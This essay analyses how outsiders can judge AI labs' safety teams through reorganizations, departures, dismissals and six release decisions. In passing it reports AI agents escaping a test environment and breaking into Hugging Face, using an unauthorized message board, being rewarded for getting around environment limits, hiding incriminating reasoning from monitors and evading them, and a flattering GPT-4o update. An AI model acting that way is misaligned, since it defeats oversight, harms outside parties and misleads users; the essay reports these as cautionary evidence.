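Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the program fell far short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It describes the six weeks as a first step, which it and OpenAI intend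 to follow with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

These evaluators can examine things that a headcount doesn't measure. Transluce will study whether OpenAI's internal tests pick up deception and manipulation. METR can form its own view, from inside Anthropic, of whether the company's models have dramatically accelerated AI research. Outsiders previously had to rely on Anthropic's account. METR's view bears on one of the company's own rules, which requires a full outside review if Anthropic concludes that such acceleration has happened and publishes a heavily redacted risk report.

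The published terms don't give any of the evaluators the right to stop a release. But Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal models the public will never see, so it won't have to rely only on reports from the company's own managers.

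## Judging layoffs, departures and dissolved teams

Whenever a lab reorganizes, an outsider has to check again who tests its models and who can stop a release. Most people hear about a reorganization through a headline about a team that closed, but the same headline can describe very different events. The lab may have laid off the whole team, moved its members elsewhere in the company with the same tasks, or kept them but dropped half their work.

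Five checks help to tell these apart:

1. List what the team did, task by task.
2. Find out who does each task now.
3. Find out whether the people left the company or moved within it.
4. See whether the team's output kept appearing on time, including its research, its test results and its part of the safety reports (system cards) that labs publish with new models.
5. See whether anyone lost a right to block a release or to take a concern higher up.

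The tasks come first because a lab can truthfully say that nobody lost their job even when nobody is doing one of the tasks any more. The fourth check can take months because researchers usually finish papers they have started, so a team's work can keep appearing long after the lab has stopped funding more of it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added the company's denial a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that OpenAI had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not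 withdraw its report.

In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risks, and neither mentions anyone losing a job. The accounts disagree about whether these people still form a team.

That depends partly on what counts as a team. A team normally has a manager, a list of members and a shared responsibility. OpenAI's statement named the head of safety and three subjects, but no head of Preparedness. The company had advertised that job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus shares. *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic to lead the team, now concentrates on AI that can improve itself. If somebody else manages Preparedness, OpenAI could settle most of the argument by naming them.

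The first two checks are more useful than arguing over the word "disbanded". The tasks in the table come from Miranda's description of the team's original remit and from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Task | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| Test for help with biological and chemical weapons | A leader who reports to Jain |
| Test for hacking ability | A leader who reports to Jain |
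| Test for AI that speeds up its own development | A leader who reports to Jain |
| Test for dangerous persuasion | OpenAI had already dropped this from the framework in 2025 |
| Study models that copy themselves or undermine their safeguards | Nobody named publicly |
| Keep the framework up to date and compare risks across subjects | Nobody named publicly |

The framework sets thresholds only for the three subjects that have leaders. It treats self-copying and undermining safeguards as topics for further research, which are easier to neglect because no release depends on them. These topics also matter more than they used to. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they used hacking skills to get around the limits of a test, which doesn't fall clearly within any one leader's subject. Constantin's main worry was that no single team now had a complete view. Jain may have one herself.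 The Safety Advisory Group sees reports on every subject, but only after someone has decided what to test.

OpenAI does well on the third check, as far as anyone can tell. Scandinaro moved within the company, and his colleagues apparently did too. But OpenAI has not published the team's size, so a few unannounced departures would be hard to spot.

The fourth check also favors OpenAI, at least for hacking. A week after the reported closure, the company said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. It paused some internal work on Astra while testing continued, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026). On August 18 OpenAI was still judging Astra against the framework. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that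 by early September the company had concluded that the model did reach that level.

So people were still running the tests and managers were still reading the results. But the testers had presumably built their methods under the old arrangement, and after the Hugging Face break-in everyone at OpenAI was watching for hacking. Biology results for the next two or three models will be a harder test, as will any sign of work on self-copying.

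On the fifth check, Preparedness had no veto to lose, but its head could raise a concern that covered several subjects at once. The three leaders report to Jain. Since safety and research merged in July, Jain has reported to a vice president responsible for both. Outsiders can't tell whether the reporting line to the top has become longer, because OpenAI had not previously named the executive this work reported to.

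"Disbanded" therefore seems too strong a word for the testing, which continued under named subjects. But in its denial, OpenAI didn't explain who is responsible for risks that cross those subjects or that nobody has thought of yet. Splitting the team could also help, since people who test a model's hacking ability may do it better alongside security engineers who know how real attacks work.

Miranda connects the change to OpenAI's plan to go public and to Sam Altman's request that staff cut back on side projects. The company had ended its Sora video app for similar reasons. If that was the motive, it isn't reassuring, but a company can simplify its organization chart for investors without making its tests worse.

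### Where the work went at other companies

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team while its total responsible AI staff was growing. The table lists other well-known cases, with sizes from press reports.

| Date | Team | Size | What the company did | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Unclear | Parted with both leaders within three months | The group continued under a new executive |
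| November 2022 | Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Fewer than 20 | Laid off nearly everyone | It seems to have stopped |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Unclear | Moved most staff to generative AI and others to AI infrastructure | Spread across product and technical teams |
| May to October 2025 | Meta, risk review | Unclear | Automated many reviews, then cut jobs | Software took over much of it |
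| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | About 25 | Dissolved the team after its leaders left | Some staff continued similar research in other teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Unclear | Dissolved the team as its leader left | Its economists got a new manager, and others joined various teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Six or seven | Dissolved the team and made its leader "chief futurist" | Other members joined various teams |

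Twitter is the simplest case. Its research team studied the company's own software and published evidence that Twitter's ranking of posts amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries it examined. After Twitter laid off the researchers, nobody was left to repeat the study. The company also made much larger cuts to moderation, which visibly slowed its responses to users' reports, but losing the small research team had no similarly visible effect.

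At Google, headcount would have been misleading. Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI group with Margaret Mitchell, left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The dispute was about whether employees could publish criticism of a technology the company was selling, and Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google was giving papers on sensitive topics an extra review. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. That May, it announced plans to double its responsible AI research staff to 200, but hiring more people doesn't restore employees' freedom to publish such criticism.

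Meta first moved its specialists closer to the products, which may have helped them hear about new features earlier. It later planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks, NPR reported in May 2025. In most cases, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an immediate decision. Meta said that people would still review new and complicated cases. For the second check, this means the task belongs partly to a program and partly to the product team that describes its own plans to it. The number of remaining reviewers matters less than how often the program approves something an experienced reviewer would have stopped. Meta could measure this by having reviewers check a random sample of the program's decisions.

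OpenAI's three smaller teams did such different work that counting them as three losses of the same kind would be misleading. Superalignment did technical research. OpenAI kept publishing work on alignment after the team closed, and Finke's count of its blog posts even shows the share about safety rising. But the research lost a leader senior enough to argue for it and a public promise of computing power for a named team.

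AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AI that could do most human work. That kind of advice is easily lost when a team's members are reassigned. An economist can study jobs under any manager, but someone whose role was to tell the leadership that it wasn't ready may join a team that doesn't want that advice.

Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people, explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), an anonymous blog post, treats the team's end after 16 months as part of a pattern of OpenAI removing the people responsible for safety. Such teams have indeed been short-lived; Superalignment, for example, lasted ten months. But nobody seems to have published how long OpenAI's other teams last, and the company reorganizes constantly. If a typical product team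 also lasts a year and a half, the short lives of safety teams would reflect OpenAI's management in general more than its attitude to safety.

### How many departures are normal?

Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024. In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, he said that by his count, about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of very advanced AI, and only about 16 were left by August. He thought people had been "individually giving up" and had not coordinated their exits.

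Even satisfied employees change jobs often in this industry, so the 14 departures should be compared with normal turnover. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI loses about 18% of its staff a year (1 − √0.67) and Anthropic about 11%. These rates cover all jobs, and safety researchers may well leave at a different rate.

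At OpenAI's turnover rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Kokotajlo's figure is more than three times that. He was a critic, and he decided who belonged to the group, but Goldman names ten people who left, and Kokotajlo makes eleven, which is too many for ordinary turnover alone to explain.

It is harder to say why they left. People follow colleagues they like working with, so the loss of two respected leaders can lead others to leave even if they have no complaint. John Schulman, one of the ten, went to Anthropic to work on alignment but wrote that he wasn't leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment. Six months later he moved again, to Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines.

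Researchers who build models change jobs too. Fortune (2026) reported that several researchers had left Thinking Machines, some of them for OpenAI. Accounts of why one of them left conflicted, but nobody took that dispute as evidence about safety.

If OpenAI has about 200 safety staff and loses them at the same rate of 18% a year, 36 people would leave each year, or three a month. A resignation that makes the news would therefore be one of many, and its value as evidence depends on who left and what they said.

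### What people say on the way out

Former employees know things that outsiders can't find out, such as which requests managers refused and whose warnings they ignored. But the people who speak publicly are not a random sample, because researchers who leave happily for a better offer rarely write essays about it, and those who stay have jobs and shares to protect.

Suppose that a careful lab and a careless one each lose 36 safety staff a year, and that 3% of those who leave the careful lab criticize it in public, compared with 15% at the careless one (both percentages are invented). The chance of at least one public critic in a year is then 67% at the careful lab (1 − 0.97³⁶) and over 99% at the careless one, so a single critic is weak evidence that a lab is careless. Five or more critics are much stronger evidence, since they would appear about 65% of the time at the careless lab but only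 about 0.4% of the time at the careful one. This assumes that each person decides independently, so five friends who resign together are weaker evidence than five people who decided separately.

Specific claims from departing staff are more useful than general ones. When Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). People at any fast-growing company might say something similar. His complaint that the team was short of compute was more useful because reporters could check it, and other people familiar with the team confirmed it. The evidence shows that one team lost a competition for resources at a company where other safety work continued. The commentary site Lawfare went further than this evidence when it concluded that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk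 seriously.

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, gave a different kind of reason when he left that October. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2024), he argued that labs cut corners partly because safety promises are hard to make believable and hard to verify. Readers can assess this argument about incentives without trusting his inside knowledge, and the problem it describes would remain even if OpenAI doubled the size of his old team.

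Some publicized departures have little to do with dangerous models. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week in February. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI around then, objected to its plans for advertising. Anyone counting "safety departures" would have to decide whether to include her.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists exposed them. We can infer almost nothing from the silence of people who left before the change, but their criticism is more believable because they risked money by speaking. People who have left since then risk less money by criticizing OpenAI, so their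 silence is slightly more reassuring, though those who hope to work at another lab may still hold back.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 is a good case for weighing these considerations. He had been at the company for three and a half years and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His essay in The Atlantic described a broken culture that moves from launch to launch with too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central argument that OpenAI finds problems by releasing products and then improving its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted safety precautions closer to those of a nuclear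 plant. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

Robinson's job makes him a strong witness on how much time testers had before a launch and what the reports left out, but a weaker one on why executives made their decisions, unless he was present for them. His main argument relies on logic and on the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him praising his former colleagues as smart and hardworking. If he is right, good people were working within a routine that produced failures anyway, and hiring more of them would not have changed that routine.

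His exit also leaves open who now leads the writing of those reports. Outsiders can check whether the next few still come out on launch day and describe problems as openly as the twelve he worked on.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Dismissals are rarer than resignations, and both the company and the employee have reasons to shape the story. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni denied the accusation in a published letter to the company's safety bodies.

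Their individual accounts differ, so OpenAI may have had three separate reasons. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote on X that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with people at other companies to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

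Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it, and that after opening a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI called the matter a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. The company didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. No outside body seems to have examined either account.

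Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a written rule that colleagues broke every week, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because they had become inconvenient. All three had posted in September about safety or about slowing down AI development. But OpenAI also had good reason to become stricter about information, since its agents had just broken into another firm's systems and its safety staff handle some of its most sensitive material. According to the letter, the policies on the incident "were being developed in real time", so an honest misunderstanding is also plausible.

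OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. Two similar disputes two and a half years apart suggest that some staff were still unsure when consulting outsiders counted as leaking.

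The three dismissed researchers made up about 1.5% of OpenAI's safety staff, too few to noticeably change a headcount, but the effect on the remaining staff could be much larger. A tester who finds something odd may now hesitate to call an outside expert, even if the dismissals were entirely fair, because OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what the three did wrong. The company's agreements with embedded evaluators, announced the following month, give outsiders approved access but don't cover what employees may say to specialists at other organizations in their everyday work.

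OpenAI could make the dismissals easier to judge without publishing personal details. It could say how many other employees it had dismissed under the same rules in the past year, and whether any of them worked on making its models more capable.

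## Comparing staffing with actual release decisions

The most direct evidence of a lab's safety capacity is a decision that changed because of something its safety staff found. Outsiders seldom see such a decision from beginning to end, but companies have explained a few of their own, and journalists have reconstructed others from employees' accounts. These accounts allow a first look at whether labs with more safety staff decide differently.

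### Five questions about a decision

An outsider can code each decision by answering the same five questions:

1. What did safety staff find before the decision?
2. What did they advise?
3. What did the company decide?
4. What did the decision cost it in time, money or customers?
5. Would outside pressure or an ordinary business reason explain the decision just as well?

A decision to hold back a release is strong evidence of safety capacity if it followed a finding, required the company to give something up, and nobody outside was demanding it. If staff found a specific hazard and told the people who decide, but the company went ahead anyway, that is strong evidence against safety capacity. Whether the hazard later caused harm matters less, because the executives couldn't have known that when they decided.

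The right answer to the second question will often be "unknown," since labs rarely publish the advice they receive. It also helps to record who supplied each answer, because a company is more believable when it admits it ignored its testers than when it says it listened to them.

### Six decisions

| Decision | What staff found | What they advised | What the company did | What it cost | Other explanations |
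|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o, May 2024 | Nothing alarming, as far as anyone has reported | Some wanted more time for tests | Launched on schedule | Evaluators' fees and a few late features | The launch date favored going ahead |
| OpenAI updates GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model "felt" slightly off | Unknown | Launched, then withdrew the update | Nothing before the launch | Good user ratings favored going ahead |
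| xAI adds Grok's image editing to X, December 2025 | Users could make illegal sexual images | They warned managers repeatedly | Launched, then added limits in January | Nothing at launch | A push for more users favored going ahead |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | Unknown | Gave it only to selected organizations | About two months of general sales | Scarce chips and publicity may have favored restraint |
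| OpenAI lets a test continue, June 2026 | AI agents were using an unauthorized message board | On-call staff saw no need to stop | Continued | Nothing | Hardly anyone outside knew |
| OpenAI pauses training and delays Astra, August 2026 | Astra might be critically good at hacking | Unknown, but the safety framework called for stronger safeguards | Paused some training for two weeks and delayed the release | Lost research time, amount unknown | A public incident, state investigators and legislators |

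The June decision was about a test, not a release, but it is relevant because the same company made the opposite choice a few weeks later.

Some well-known disputes are too poorly documented to code. Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts had accused OpenAI of leaving out required safeguards after GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said its framework did not require them in that case. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI's own staff found or advised, so they would have to guess the first two answers.

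### Two launches of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three anonymous sources, reported that testers had compressed their work into a single week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

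A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the schedule had been tight but said a week was enough. He had raised the problem with executives in April, and they had agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests revealed anything alarming. The team practiced for weeks beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said it had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work.

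Nobody claims that the tests found a serious hazard, and employees had expected the model to pass. Executives therefore didn't overrule a finding, so the episode is weaker evidence against OpenAI than the story of the party suggests. It does show that the launch date determined how long the tests lasted. The fallback plan would be good evidence of safety capacity if OpenAI had needed it and used it. Extra testers could have run more tests that week, but the Safety Advisory Group would still have had little time to read the results.

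The second case is an update to the same model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update led GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. Engineers had made several changes at once, including one that rewarded the model during training when users clicked "thumbs up", and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

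Before the launch, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The company relied on the user ratings and later said this was "the wrong call". It rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, noticed a problem by Sunday the 27th, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

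The evidence in this case is unusually strong because the company is describing its own mistake. But the warning was vague. Executives had to weigh a few people's unease against good numbers, and even a careful company will sometimes get that wrong.

The people who felt uneasy were experienced model designers, and many counts of safety staff would leave them out. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. One person with a test for flattery might have made a difference where twenty more biology testers would not. OpenAI promised afterward to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user ratings are good. It could support that promise by describing a launch it has since blocked for this reason.

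### Grok's image editor

In December 2025, xAI added its Grok chatbot's image-editing tools to the social network X, letting anyone with an account alter photographs of real people. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. At the time, xAI's own safety team had two to four people.

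Users soon made sexualized images with Grok, as the safety teams had feared. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million of them from December 29 to January 8, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Elon Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. xAI first limited image generation to paying users, then announced on January 14 that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

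By the five questions, this is the clearest failure in the table. The warnings were specific, reached managers before the launch, and concerned a possible crime. Safety staff can't get much credit for the January limits, because by then regulators in several countries were making inquiries and the public was outraged. French authorities then searched X's Paris offices on February 3, according to *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026). Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December, so going ahead with the launch had brought the company new users.

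The team's small size probably contributed. X's safety staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact, and a team of two or three people has little time to answer anyone. Three senior employees who worked on safety and model behavior announced their departures around the same time. But *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* quotes a source who said Musk told staff at a recent meeting that he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Under an owner who wants fewer restrictions, 200 safety staff might have written more warnings without changing the launch. Musk may also be the reason the team was so small.

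xAI advertised for more safety staff after the scandal. The ceremonial hypothesis predicts this, but so does the theory that the company learned from its mistake. In July the Future of Life Institute still reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

### Anthropic's restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute, and could write working attacks without human guidance, for under $50 in the cheapest runs. Epoch AI's outside review that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend.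 Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

The finding was real, and holding back probably cost Anthropic money. For two months it had no model of this class on general sale, in a market where rivals release something every few weeks. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what its safety staff recommended, so an outsider can't tell whether they persuaded reluctant executives or everyone agreed from the start. Business reasons for limiting the release are also hard to rule out, because a lab that is short of chips gives up less by turning customers away, and calling a model too dangerous for the public is good advertising.

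Restraint isn't obviously safer either. OpenAI argued in a cybersecurity plan that powerful hacking tools should not be "confined to a small number of selected organizations", because many others have systems to defend. A hospital that Anthropic didn't select might well agree, though OpenAI had an interest in making this argument.

Days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. Without the fifth question, someone counting withdrawn models might credit Anthropic's safety staff with the suspension, although the company had presumably judged the model safe enough to release.

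### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI's pause had two triggers, and the company announced its measures bit by bit. The table puts them in order.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents using an unauthorized message board and going online without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July | OpenAI's agents escape a test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face |
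| After the incident | OpenAI stops research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, and pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks |
| August 7 | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is critically good at hacking, delays its release, and pauses internal work on it that doesn't meet new security rules |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
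| August 28 | The large run restarts |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" but judges its safeguards good enough for release, while still holding back some small experimental runs |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of AI development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

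The delay of Astra is better evidence of safety capacity than the training pause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, and told the public the next day. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The finding led within hours to a decision that followed a rule OpenAI had written earlier.

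The training pause followed a break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI could hardly have ignored. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but wrote on September 1 that it had paused training after the incident to make its infrastructure more secure. OpenAI also had a technical reason to stop this kind of training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a later company report which found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the limits of their environment.

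OpenAI was under strong outside pressure by August. Members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents. But the government doesn't seem to have ordered the delay. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

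OpenAI's staff also had a warning in June, but there was no scandal then, and the test continued. The company has since written that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The comparison suggests that public attention made a difference in August, but doesn't prove it. The evidence of danger was also much weaker in June, and on-call staff who stopped a test at every alarm would have trouble finishing any work.

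Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much the company lost by holding back. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the delay, but the company hadn't published a planned release date, so outsiders can't tell how late it was. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI sells AI for defending computer networks and sees those sales as a critical source of revenue. Customers will want to know that such a product won't attack them. At launch, only a small group of testers got access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because Astra was using so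 much capacity. A company short of capacity loses less from a slow launch than one with idle servers.

OpenAI's testers also found problems that didn't stop the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than the previous model to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it partly because it broke safety rules less often than the previous model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it got about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

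In another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, the previous model tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable everywhere. The release decision may have been reasonable, but only one of these two findings by the same staff delayed Astra.

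### What the cases suggest about headcount

xAI had by far the fewest safety staff of the three companies and the worst record. It took more than two weeks to restrict image editing on X, while OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update after four days. This fits the idea of a minimum size below which a safety function can't work, although Musk's dislike of restrictions explains the case about as well.

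Among the large labs, staff numbers don't distinguish the more cautious decisions from the less cautious ones. OpenAI let a test continue in June and weeks later paused its training, its first safety pause. It can't have hired many people in between. Other signs were getting worse. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported a run of departures that included the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The pause also came within weeks of the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Anyone who judged the company by its staffing that July would have expected it to show less restraint.

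After disclosing on July 30 that its own models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic said it had stopped testing them on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both labs seem to have reacted more to incidents than to any change in their staff.

In three of the four decisions to go ahead, someone had noticed a warning sign. Testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o's update, X's safety teams warned about Grok, and an alarm went off in June. These failures came after the hazard was found, the stage in the chain of probabilities where adding people to search for hazards helps least. But the pattern may partly reflect what journalists can report. An ignored warning makes a good story and former employees can describe it, but they have no warning to leak if nobody gave one.

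Six cases are too few to settle much. Even if the two cases of restraint had come from the two best-staffed teams, chance alone would produce that result one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to choose two decisions out of six.

The cases are also far from a random sample, because a decision usually becomes public when it went badly or the company is proud of it. If a lab's testers find ten serious hazards in a year, and executives quietly fix eight and ignore two, one of which causes a scandal, the only decision in the newspapers will be a failure, even though the lab acted on 80% of the findings. A second lab that acts on one finding out of ten and announces it will look perfect. Google DeepMind doesn't appear in the table, which could mean that it has never had a serious hazard, that it fixes them quietly, or that its staff don't talk to reporters.

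Labs also tend to hire more testers as their models become more dangerous, and such models create more reasons to hold back a release and more chances for accidents. OpenAI had no model like Astra to hold back in 2024. If it now has more testers and more delayed launches than it did then, the increased danger of its models could be the cause of both. A fair comparison would use cases with similarly severe hazards.

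### Why safety grades can't settle it

Headcounts could be compared with an existing measure of how well labs behave, and the best-known candidate is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The labs with hundreds of safety staff did better than the lab with a handful, which looks like evidence that staff matter.

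But the reviewers had information about staffing when they gave those grades. Their evidence included a company survey with a section on safety teams, and their first recommendation to xAI was to build a substantial one. One of the 37 indicators also covers technical safety research, and a bigger team will produce more of it.

A little of this is enough to create a misleading correlation. Suppose that the quality of labs' decisions has nothing to do with their staffing, and that both vary equally between labs. If reviewers give staffing a quarter of the weight and decisions the rest, the correlation between grades and staffing will be

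0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.32

even though extra staff achieve nothing. If they weight the two equally, it rises to about 0.71. Nobody can remove the effect afterward, because the reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

The July grades also can't reflect OpenAI's pause or the Hugging Face incident, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

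Some of the evidence behind the index's grades would be more useful on its own. The index includes Stanford's safety benchmarks, which test the models themselves, so a lab gets no extra points there for having a large team. But the benchmarks only cover a fixed set of situations, which labs can train for, and they can't show whether executives listened to their safety staff.

The index is still useful for comparing companies' overall safety practices, as its reviewers intended. A well-staffed safety team may deserve credit as one of those practices, but an outsider can't use a grade that includes this credit to find out whether the team changes releases.

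### Data for a real test

A real test would need a record of every important decision, including the ones that nobody hears about. For each release, update or large training run, a lab could record:

- how many safety staff it had of each kind when testing began, in full-time equivalents
- how many days and how much computing power the testers had with the final version
- each serious hazard they found, with a severity rating from before the decision
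- their written advice, such as release, release with conditions, delay or don't release
- what the company decided, who decided it, and how long any delay lasted
- serious hazards that came to light in the six months after release

Researchers could then compare a lab's decisions when its testing team was large for its workload with the same lab's decisions when the team was small, as Kalev and colleagues did with diversity staff. Comparing a lab with itself would keep a founder's lasting attitude to risk from distorting the result. Researchers would still have to watch for other changes that coincided with the new staff, such as a new chief executive or a public scandal.

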